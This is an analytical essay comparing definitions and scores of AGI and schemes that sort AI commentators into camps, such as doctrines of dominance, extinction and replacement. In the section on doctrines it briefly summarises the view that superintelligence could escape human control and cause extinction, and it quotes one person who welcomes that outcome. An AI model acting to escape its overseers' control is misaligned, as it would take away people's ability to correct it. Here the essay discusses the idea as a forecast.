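Wang and colleagues identify AGI with AI-3. They argue that such a system would not behave exactly like a person, because behaviour depends on experience as well as mental functions, and a machine has neither a human body nor a human upbringing. Defining general intelligence by human behaviour would also rule out animal and extraterrestrial intelligence. The older term "strong AI" covers both AI-1 and AI-3, which can cause confusion. Wang and colleagues were replying to Braga and Logan, who had argued that AGI is impossible. In their view, Braga and Logan had attributed the goal of AI-1 and the achievements of AI-2 to people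 working on AI-3.

They also propose measuring a system's intelligence by S′(t), the rate at which its total problem-solving ability, S(t), improves. A chess program that beats everyone but never improves would score zero. Most machine-learning systems improve towards a ceiling, so their S′(t) shrinks towards zero. Many AGI projects, including their own, aim for a constant positive S′(t).

Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are hard to place in this scheme. Wang and colleagues put deep learning under AI-2 and thought it unreasonable to expect an AI-2 technique to develop into AI-3. Language models are based on deep learning, and developers first train them on a single task, predicting the next word. But people can ask them to do almost anything. In Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that this already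 made them AGI, because predicting text well requires extensive knowledge about the world. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less reading. Bach's objection is close to Wang and colleagues' measure, since it concerns how a system learns rather than how much it can do.

### Nine choices

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) offers a more detailed taxonomy. It is based on "influential accounts" of AGI, including some that use other terms, such as "human-level AI" or "strong AI", so it shows which choices people make when they define AGI, but not how common each choice is. The paper sets apart "deflationary" definitions, which are supposed to provide only a common language, and describes nine points on which definitions differ.

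| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic value | AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Other kinds of work count too |
| Embodiment | It can go into an average American home and make coffee | Only non-physical tasks count |
| Process or outcome | It must think as people do, or be conscious | Only what it can accomplish matters |
| Generality | It must be good at everything | It must match human results, whatever its mix of abilities |
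| Individualism | Compare one system with one person | Compare it with groups, even with all of humanity |
| Instrumentality | Intelligence is skill at reaching any given goal | It includes judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Measurability | Use only criteria that someone can test | Allow criteria that are hard or impossible to test |
| Tasks and benchmarks | The strengths of language models are the most important part | Arithmetic and logic are indispensable |
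| General factor (*g*) | One underlying factor explains performance across tests, as some psychologists think it does in people | A common factor is only one possible explanation of correlated scores |

In Lazarsfeld's terms, the nine questions form a property space without types. If each were answered yes or no, they would give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, far more than anybody needs. The questions also overlap, because a definition that requires embodiment must include physical tasks. The paper itself describes many of the choices as differences of emphasis. The questions therefore work better as a checklist for reading a definition than as a set of categories.

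The paper's main thesis is that each of these choices expresses a value. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval of it. A definition based on economically valuable work implies that other work matters less. If intelligence is only skill at reaching given goals, a machine could be perfectly intelligent without being able to question the goals its owner sets.

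People do seem to make value judgements when they choose a definition of artificial general intelligence, but whether a system meets that definition can still be a plain fact. For example, if the test is making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, we can observe whether a robot does it.

### Two scales

Some researchers have tried to replace the variety of definitions with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Performance has five levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. On this scale, a chess engine can be a superhuman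 narrow system, and the chatbots of 2023 were emerging general systems.

The proposal was presented as a common language, and *Unsocial Intelligence* classes it as deflationary, at least at first. But it excludes physical tasks without explaining why. It also rejects a rival test, whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because that test might create risks of misaligned AI. The best scale for assessing risk may not be the best one for tracking progress, and a person has to decide which purpose comes first. A more practical difficulty is that "a wide range" of tasks is vague, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*.

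*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill across that range. The paper divides this standard into ten components taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each component is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The paper grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

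| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

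Memory storage is the ability to learn something and remember it later, which a model needs to answer a question about yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide models' weak memory storage by giving them enough working memory to hold whole collections of documents, a workaround they call a "capability contortion". A model with no memory storage that was perfect at everything else would still score 90%, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. They describe the equal weights as one of many possible choices.

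The method of combining the scores matters a great deal. A plain average lets mathematics make up for missing memory. *Coherence-based measure of AGI* instead uses generalized means. If each component is rescaled to a number x between 0 and 1, the mean with exponent p is

M(p) = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 0.5, it scores about 49%. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5's score falls to zero because one of its components is zero. Averaging over a range of exponents gives GPT-5 about 24%. So people who accept every entry in the table can still disagree about whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way.

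*A bad definition of AGI* objects instead that the ten components miss whatever makes language models seem shallow next to a twelve-year-old. Its example is a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. The objection is hard to assess because the post doesn't say precisely what is missing, but a later model provides some support. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

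In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for newer models. Newer models would very probably score higher on the reasoning component, since they are far better at the kind of abstract puzzles it includes. Their total would depend heavily on whether graders credit the newer ways of carrying information from one session to the next as memory storage or dismiss them as contortions.

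### The case against a single term

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, think that better definitions would not go far enough. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- The shared word creates an illusion of consensus.
- Vague concepts encourage bad science, because nobody can refute a claim whose terms are undefined.
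- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Luck and financial incentives select the goals of research. Reporting in 2024 suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from OpenAI's public definition.
- "Generality" lets researchers postpone decisions about what a system is for. The paper counts eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including variety of tasks and variety of data.
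- The communities and academic disciplines that AI affects have little say in its goals.

They recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people. They concede that a better definition might avoid the traps, but argue that people who want AGI as a goal usually want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for careful definitions to contain.

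This argument is mainly about what researchers should aim for. Even someone who accepts all of it needs to know what Altman or Marcus means by "AGI" to classify their views.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more formal argument. He thinks that "this system is AGI" has no truth value until the speaker fills in several blanks, and writes the claim as

AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, 𝒯 is a family of tasks, μ specifies how often each task comes up, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, examples, time and tools. The system must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires the system to reach a threshold θ with probability at least 1 − δ when a task is drawn according to μ.

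It follows that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof is to compare a world containing only a task the system does well with a world containing only a task it does badly. A second theorem concerns small changes in the mix. If δ is 5% and a system passes 98% of tasks, replacing 6% of the mix with a task it always fails lowers its pass rate to 0.94 × 98% ≈ 92%, so it no longer qualifies as AGI.

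The theorem requires a change larger than δ to do this, so Majumdar's claim that "arbitrarily small" changes can do it is too strong. If only 1% of the mix is replaced, the same system still passes on 97% of tasks and satisfies the breadth axiom. The axioms also have the odd consequence that a system already perfect without tools could not be AGI, because one axiom requires that access to tools improve the system's average performance by a fixed amount.

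Still, "as good as a human" doesn't specify which human, at what, or with how much time. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept this, because their ten equally weighted components specify most of these details. They argue that an undefined term leads to unproductive debates, whereas a shared measure lets people find out who was wrong. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, discuss a claim by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AGI is around a decade away. To check this claim, we would need to know what Karpathy would accept as AGI. Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, forecasts a 50% chance that some system scores at least 95% on that paper's measure by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Events can count against that forecast even if the measure doesn't capture the true meaning of "AGI", although graders may still disagree over a few points.

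### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, which ran one of the most impressive tests, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), 吴 (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems,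 but 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes.

The table applies five definitions to these results. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig proposed the first in 2023. The second comes from the consultancy Forrester, whose *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes a first stage called "competent AGI".

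| Definition | What it requires | Is Astra AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Follows instructions across a wide variety of topics, tasks, media and languages | Yes, and so were the models of 2023 |
| Forrester | Effective within a specific domain and under close supervision | Yes |
| ARC Prize | Can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not established; the games cover only some skills |
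| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% on ten cognitive components | No official score |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Highly autonomous, and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No, on present evidence |

Forrester's requirement of close supervision is nearly the opposite of the high autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks where a 50% success rate is acceptable, but only about 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. The office tests don't compare Astra with people across the whole economy, so they can't prove that it falls short of the charter's standard. But they also don't show that it outperforms people at most paid work, because it failed more than half of the tasks and much paid work is physical.

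A single definition can give two answers about whether a system is AGI. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to be as efficient as humans, but the result depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money. With OpenAI's harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It was much less efficient in money, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. The definition also leaves unclear whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its harness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

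Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, avoids some of this trouble by stating a definition first. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick asks whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answers "almost", because its abilities are still uneven. When asked to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had written it. Mollick stopped the experiment before the model could run the business, and thinks that if AGI means consistently running a business without help, we probably don't have it yet.

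Suppose that two people accept all these results and also agree about the future. Both expect AI to spread at an ordinary pace for another 25 years, until a system outperforms people at most paid work, including research, and sets off an intelligence explosion with good results. One uses Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, so she says that AGI is already here and that growth has not been explosive. This puts her in row 3 of the earlier table of nine positions, with the gradualists. The other uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, so he says that AGI is 25 years away and will bring explosive growth. This puts him in row 5, which the example assigned to the sceptics. If a researcher asked them when a system will outperform people at most paid work, without mentioning AGI, they would give the same date.

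## Sorting authors into camps

Few people in this dispute have answered a questionnaire that begins with a fixed definition, so sorting them usually means working from what they have published. One common method is to read the texts, group the ones that resemble each other, and name each group. The other is to choose two or more questions first, then place each author by their answers.

### Groups found by reading

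The 26 replies that a journal published to Chalmers's 2010 article are a small, well-documented example of the first procedure. Chalmers sorted them by stance in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He counted four as convinced that a singularity is likely, about eleven as leaning that way or at least discussing the possibility sympathetically, three as mildly sceptical, and about seven as wholly sceptical.

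That makes 25 of the 26 replies. The remaining one, by the philosopher Richard Brown, is mainly about consciousness, and Chalmers gives it no stance. A second count sorts all 26 by main topic. Chalmers names the authors in both counts, so we can combine the two.

| Stance | Will it happen? | How to manage it | What it would be like | Consciousness | Personal identity | Links to other fields | Total |
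| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convinced | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sympathetic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Mildly sceptical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No stance given | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **2** | **26** |

All seven of the wholly sceptical replies are about whether AI or a singularity will happen, but only four of the 15 convinced or sympathetic ones are. The convinced and sympathetic authors lead by 15 to 10 overall, but trail by four to eight among the replies that mainly address that question. Someone who expects no singularity has little reason to write about how to manage one. The totals therefore depend on the mix of topics, which could easily have been different.

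The stances also combine opinion with tone. Authors in the first group think a singularity is likely, while an author could be placed in the second just for treating the idea sympathetically. Chalmers counts Robin Hanson as mildly sceptical because Hanson complained that the conclusion of Chalmers's argument was too weak to matter. Hanson thought rising IQ scores and cultural development would raise intelligence without limit anyway. Chalmers fairly calls this attitude deflationary, but Hanson did not doubt that intelligence would reach the level Chalmers described.

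Even so, Chalmers lists every text, says where he put nearly all of them, and writes "about" where he is unsure. Few later authors do this. It allows anyone who has read the replies to dispute a placement.

Rodrigues (2024), in *General artificial intelligence*, sorts a longer reading list into a singularity paradigm and an anti-singularity paradigm, each with three sub-paradigms. One sub-paradigm holds that thought can run on many kinds of physical material, and an opposing one holds that a machine can process symbols without understanding them. Rodrigues warns that the divisions are very rudimentary and the boundaries blurred. The first two pro-singularity sub-paradigms, one about gradual improvement by imitating the brain and the other about machine learning, have seven and five representatives, with four people (Turing, Minsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil) in both. This overlap makes the scheme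 more suitable for listing ideas than for sorting people.

*Making AI Inevitable* also describes two camps and splits each into a strong and a weak variant according to how its members approach epistemic risk, roughly the risk of being wrong. It sets aside whether AGI would be good or bad. The sceptics it describes are eclectic, united only by disbelief that AI can or will meet people's high expectations. A camp defined by what its members deny will often be mixed, because people can reject the same claim for unrelated reasons.

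### Three doctrines and a missing fourth

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sort experts by what they expect advanced AI to do to the world:

- The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could cheaply disable every rival's defences. Once AI systems do most AI research, even a small lead keeps growing. The builders keep control of what they have built.
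- The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence, and will then die out or permanently lose its power over events.
- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many of the tasks people do now, but will leave the basic economic and geopolitical order standing.

Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines both expect that superintelligence could come soon, and both think that nobody could regain control of one that pursued the wrong goals. They disagree about whether researchers will learn to control such a system before somebody builds it. Supporters of the replacement doctrine agree with one another much less. Some expect displaced workers to retrain without much trouble, while others expect nearly everyone to be unemployed. They mostly share the view that AI will not kill everyone, give one power control of the world or end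 the economy.

Amadori and colleagues surveyed expert statements, emphasizing primary sources, and observed that the views "fit naturally into three categories". They don't explain how they chose the experts, how many statements they read, or what rule assigns a statement to a doctrine. They acknowledge that the categories sometimes overlap and that many experts hedge. Many supporters of the dominance doctrine also see a significant chance of catastrophe. Some supporters of the extinction doctrine accept that rival powers will race each other, and argue that racing makes a loss of control more likely. Their three fairly clear examples are Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for dominance; Yudkowsky for extinction; and the AI researcher Yann LeCun for replacement.

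All four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, or at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They are therefore taking part in the dispute they classify, on a side close to the extinction doctrine. This doesn't make the classification wrong, but it is a reason to read the wording closely. In their conclusion, for example, they describe people who treat AI as a standard technological race as "heedless or even dismissive of superintelligence ambitions".

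A more serious problem is that some views fit none of the three doctrines. Suppose someone expects superintelligence within ten years and expects its builders to keep it under control. This person also expects several countries to get it at about the same time, so that none can dominate the others. In this future, medicine cures most diseases and hardly anyone works for a living. A natural substruction of the three doctrines uses three questions, and this person's answers match none of the doctrines.

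| Does AI overturn the present order? | Do people keep control of it? | Does one power dominate? | Doctrine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | – | – | Replacement |
| yes | no | – | Extinction |
| yes | yes | yes | Dominance |
| yes | yes | no | none |

Neither dominance nor replacement fits the person's view. Some supporters of dominance hope for a peaceful outcome, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and uses diplomacy to stop others from building superintelligence, but this still requires somebody to win. Replacement does not fit because its central claim is that the economic and geopolitical order survives. The gap matters in practice because Amadori and colleagues expect the doctrines to shape what countries do. A minister who thought the list was complete might consider winning the race, stopping it, or treating AI like any other industry, but not sharing the technology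 by treaty.

The second row is also too narrow, because a person could expect machines to escape human control and not mind. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* reports that the founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster AI progress, considers himself a "post-humanist" and thinks intelligence must move to non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. The founder expects and welcomes something close to what the extinction doctrine predicts.

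### The forecasters' archetypes

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also found three groups by reading, but they were reading for dates and mechanisms. Their review, which the research organization RAND published in April 2026, calls the groups archetypes:

- Scaling maximalists think that existing methods, with more computing power and help from AI in doing the research, will produce AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s.
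- Paradigm shift advocates think that deep learning is a sound foundation but that AGI needs more than scaling. Some of them expect the missing ideas in the 2030s or 2040s, others in the 2050s or later.
- Economic sceptics think that AI will change the economy slowly whatever it can do, because of regulation, a lack of robots and factories, and the time organizations need to adjust. They expect the transformation in the 2040s or later.

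Sarma and colleagues describe the three archetypes as ideal types and say that individual experts may hold hybrid views. They also point out that economic scepticism is a separate dimension. A scaling maximalist who expects AGI in 2029 can also be an economic sceptic who expects little economic change before 2045. The list therefore combines two questions, whether scaling is enough and whether the economy will change quickly, which would give four combinations of answers rather than three. None of the archetypes fits someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

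Large language models wrote most of the text, while the researchers supplied outlines, checked every citation and revised the drafts over many rounds. The researchers say their work was not a systematic review. They recommend using the archetypes to test a policy against several possible futures, not to decide who is right.

The archetypes and the doctrines group people differently, so you can't infer much about what someone thinks AGI will do from how they think it will come about. Sarma and colleagues give Aschenbrenner, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and others as examples of scaling maximalism. Amadori and colleagues divide these examples among all three of their doctrines. They put Aschenbrenner under dominance, cite *AI 2027* for the extinction doctrine, and say that Amodei can be considered to embody replacement. The replacement doctrine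 also includes LeCun and Marcus, whom Sarma and colleagues class as paradigm shift advocates.

### Groups made by crossing questions

An author who starts from questions can see every combination of answers, including those that nobody has named. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil did this in Boston Review in 2017, with two axes for sorting futurists: how strongly they believe in a singularity, and how worried they are. This gives four types:

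- People who believe in a singularity and welcome it. O'Neil's examples include Kurzweil and people who want to live forever.
- People who believe in it and worry. They include the users of Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and the effective altruists who work on existential risk.
- People who leave the singularity out of it and praise technology, often for a fee. One example is a futurist employed by a credit card company to focus on "positive futures".
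- People who don't believe in it but worry anyway, mainly about algorithms that already filter job applicants and influence prison sentences. O'Neil puts herself here.

The axes cover every position, at least if everyone can answer both questions, but applying them is harder. The technology enthusiasts fall into the third group because they don't specifically discuss the singularity, though they may still believe in it.

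By 2017 Elon Musk had spoken of computers turning hostile, so the two axes put him with the worried believers. O'Neil does put him there, but says she is shoving him in, because someone so rich and powerful "probably belongs in the first group". Wealth is not one of her axes, but she also describes each type by its money, sex and race. She describes the first group as mostly white, male and extremely rich, and her own as having no money and not much influence. These descriptions may be accurate as generalizations, but when they affect where she places people, they add a hidden third axis to the scheme. O'Neil calls the exercise unscientific and says her taxonomy doesn't really matter to the average person.

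*VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts narratives in the American media, rather than people, along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a narrative makes AI look, effectiveness is how well AI works, and trajectory is how fast things are moving.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hype | positive | strong | fast | Sam Altman, Ray Kurzweil, the investor Marc Andreessen |
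| Doom | negative | strong | fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow | Gary Marcus, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow | the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Three dimensions with two values each would give eight combinations. Morris merges effectiveness and trajectory into one axis, because they go together in many narratives, and so draws only four boxes. This is a functional reduction in Lazarsfeld's sense, but Morris notes that the two don't go together in Normalcy. Nor do they go together for the economic sceptic who thinks that AI systems will soon match most experts, but that hospitals and courts will take decades to make full use of them. This view combines strong effectiveness with a slow trajectory, so it has no obvious place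 on the merged axis.

Trajectory combines the speeds of technical progress, adoption and impact. Morris notes that Denial narratives seem to contradict themselves, because they often combine the claims that AI doesn't work and that society is adopting it too quickly. Separating the speeds resolves this, since companies can rush to buy a product that doesn't work, and people may still lose their jobs to it. But it would also turn three dimensions into five and eight combinations into 32, too many for a framework meant to help the general public judge what they read.

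### One axis that was really four

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined a division that had become standard in AI ethics research. "Near-term" issues included privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, while "long-term" issues were mostly about AGI and superintelligence. Some authors also spoke of two communities, which Seth Baum called presentists and futurists.

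Prunkl and Whittlestone collected definitions from the literature and found that authors used different criteria for near-term and long-term issues. Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise, or become much larger, when AI is much more advanced. The first definition is based on dates and the second on what machines can do, so an issue can satisfy both or neither.

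They replace the single distinction with four, all of them matters of degree:

- Capabilities: does the research concern present systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher look at effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

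Separating capabilities from impacts draws attention to a neglected set of issues, the long-term effects of systems that already exist. For example, current algorithms might make some inequalities permanent, even without superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone have an interest in pointing this area out, since they say most of their research is in it, but the area does exist and the old labels didn't cover it.

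Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of the harm that sorting authors into two camps can do. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being near. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the risk today. Critics who assume that anyone worried about superintelligence must expect it soon will spend time attacking a premise that Bostrom doesn't need.

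Prunkl and Whittlestone plot issues and research groups on two of their dimensions, capabilities and impacts, but warn that no two-dimensional plot can show the reasons for people's priorities. Two researchers who work on biased algorithms might appear at the same point on the plot, though one chose the topic because she thinks advanced AI is very far off and the other because he thinks the worst-off people in society should get help first. Evidence that AGI is near would give the first researcher much more reason to change subject than the second.

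### Names that take sides

Some schemes give one group a favourable name, such as "realists". *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, divides experts into boosters, doomers and realists. It explains that outsiders find the debate hard to follow because two of the groups unite against the third on almost every issue. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers agree that something like AGI could come within a few years.

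This explains some odd alliances well, such as LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell arguing on the same side of a public debate for incompatible reasons. It works less well as a classification. The post lists LeCun as a booster, but Sarma and colleagues quote his prediction that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer, and he thinks that today's language models can't get there. One commenter pointed out that the triangle has no corner for the heads of the leading AI companies, who say that AI might kill everyone but are building it. They would side with the doomers on all three issues above, so a fourth question, how hard it is to make AI safe, is needed to separate the two groups.

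Another commenter objected that "realist" prejudges the issue. The post's author had chosen the word partly because it would offend nobody, but no one wants to be the opposite of a realist. *VET* has unflattering names for nearly everybody. Few people would call their own view Hype or Denial, and Morris does argue that all four narratives exaggerate something. She notices the same problem in an earlier scheme by Gilardi and colleagues, which has a category called "balanced risk". Views like Normalcy would probably end up there, and the name makes them sound like the correct ones, whereas Morris thinks they seriously underestimate how fast AI is moving.

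*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides people into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The warriors talk about national security and competition with China. Its writers say they agree with the reformers, who worry about present harms, and they include O'Neil as an example of a reformer, which matches where she placed herself. Both this scheme and the triangle have one group for people who fear extinction and another for people who worry about the misuse of power, but the warriors are different from the boosters in the triangle's third corner.

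The most openly partisan scheme comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) divided the debate into two "Churches". Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. AItheists believe that computers only shuffle symbols and that true AI therefore can't exist. Floridi finds both views mistaken and takes what he calls the correct middle ground, arguing that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible, and that what matters is how people use the machines they have.

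Floridi begins the article by complaining that philosophers reduce everything to two alternatives, and his own case supports the complaint. He says that he belongs to neither side, but others have put him on both. John Searle, whom Floridi counts as an AItheist, had reviewed one of his books and taken him for a believer in true AI. Nine years later Rodrigues listed Floridi among the opponents of the singularity, under two of the three sub-paradigms. The definition of Singularitarians also fits Kurzweil poorly, because it includes fear of domination and he welcomes the singularity.

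Justen avoids some of these difficulties by sorting social groups. To count as a "tribe", a group needs shared beliefs about AI, camaraderie, and some common infrastructure, such as conferences, online forums or funding. AI safety qualifies despite serious internal quarrels, and so does a camp concerned with ethics and bias. The view that AI is a normal technology does not qualify, because nobody holds conferences or spends millions to promote it, but it is one of Morris's four narratives. Both decisions are reasonable, since an idea can be influential without having a community. Justen adds that knowing someone's tribe isn't enough to know exactly what they believe. He also discloses that his employer receives money from a major funder of AI safety.

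### One essay in three schemes

Amodei is the best test case because three of these schemes cite the same text, his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Any differences in how they classify it can't result from Amodei changing his mind.

| Scheme | Where it puts the essay | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarma and colleagues | Scaling maximalism | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, as AI systems help to produce their successors |
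| Amadori and colleagues | Replacement doctrine | AI automates most jobs and speeds up science without completely upending the present order |
| Morris | Hype | AI is good, powerful and arriving fast |

Scaling maximalism and Hype are compatible. Both require fast progress, and Morris adds that the essay is favourable to AI. The replacement doctrine fits less well with them. Its supporters typically expect slower progress than other experts do, so Amadori and colleagues have to mention Amodei and Altman as exceptions. Amadori and colleagues also say that, under the doctrine, AI will not autonomously produce technological breakthroughs, but they list among its boldest predictions Amodei's suggestion that AI could help people cure most diseases and live twice as long. The essay would fit better in the missing fourth row of the table of doctrines if its author thinks that no single power will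 dominate.

It isn't clear that Amodei thinks so. Amadori and colleagues also cite the same essay in their section on dominance, for the idea that a coalition of democracies could use its lead in AI to promote democratic reform. If we classify the man instead of the essay, he also falls under their extinction doctrine, where they list his estimate of the risk as 10–25% (a figure that includes deliberate misuse). Morris likewise names him under Doom, as a signatory of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

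None of this shows that Amodei contradicts himself, since someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe can still write an essay about the other 80%. The schemes have trouble because they assume that each person predicts one outcome. Assigning people to the outcome they consider most likely could settle the matter, but it would put Amodei outside the extinction doctrine along with LeCun, whose estimate is 0%, even though the two disagree strongly about whether the danger is real.

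Kurzweil is much easier to place. Chalmers counts him as convinced, O'Neil as a believer who isn't worried, Rodrigues as a representative of the singularity paradigm and Morris as an author of Hype. These placements agree because the schemes are based on much the same questions, which he has answered clearly for decades. But none of the four labels reflects the fact that he doesn't predict a singularity in the strict sense.

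One way to avoid giving a person a single label is to code topics. *Why They Disagree* (2025) includes a table that counts optimistic, pessimistic and neutral treatments of many topics. Chemical and nuclear weapons made with the help of AI came up twice, both times pessimistically, and combining AI with mixed reality came up twice, both times optimistically. How AI develops and learns got one of each. The counts are too small to conclude much about any one topic, but the format can record the same person as hopeful about medicine and alarmed about weapons.

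### Would two readers agree?

Suppose a researcher gives 30 essays to two readers, who independently assign each essay to one of three types. They agree on 24 of them, or 80%, but they would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. If each reader uses the three types equally often, they would agree on about a third of the essays by guessing alone, because 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

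κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70. Chance accounts for 10 of the 30 possible agreements, and the readers achieved 14 of the remaining 20. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement, although the cut-offs are arbitrary.

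The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If both readers put 80% of the essays in one type and 10% in each of the other two, they would agree on 66% by chance (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), and kappa falls to 0.41. A type as broad as the replacement doctrine could easily produce this pattern in a collection of ordinary newspaper articles. The readers would agree most of the time because they both chose that type so often.

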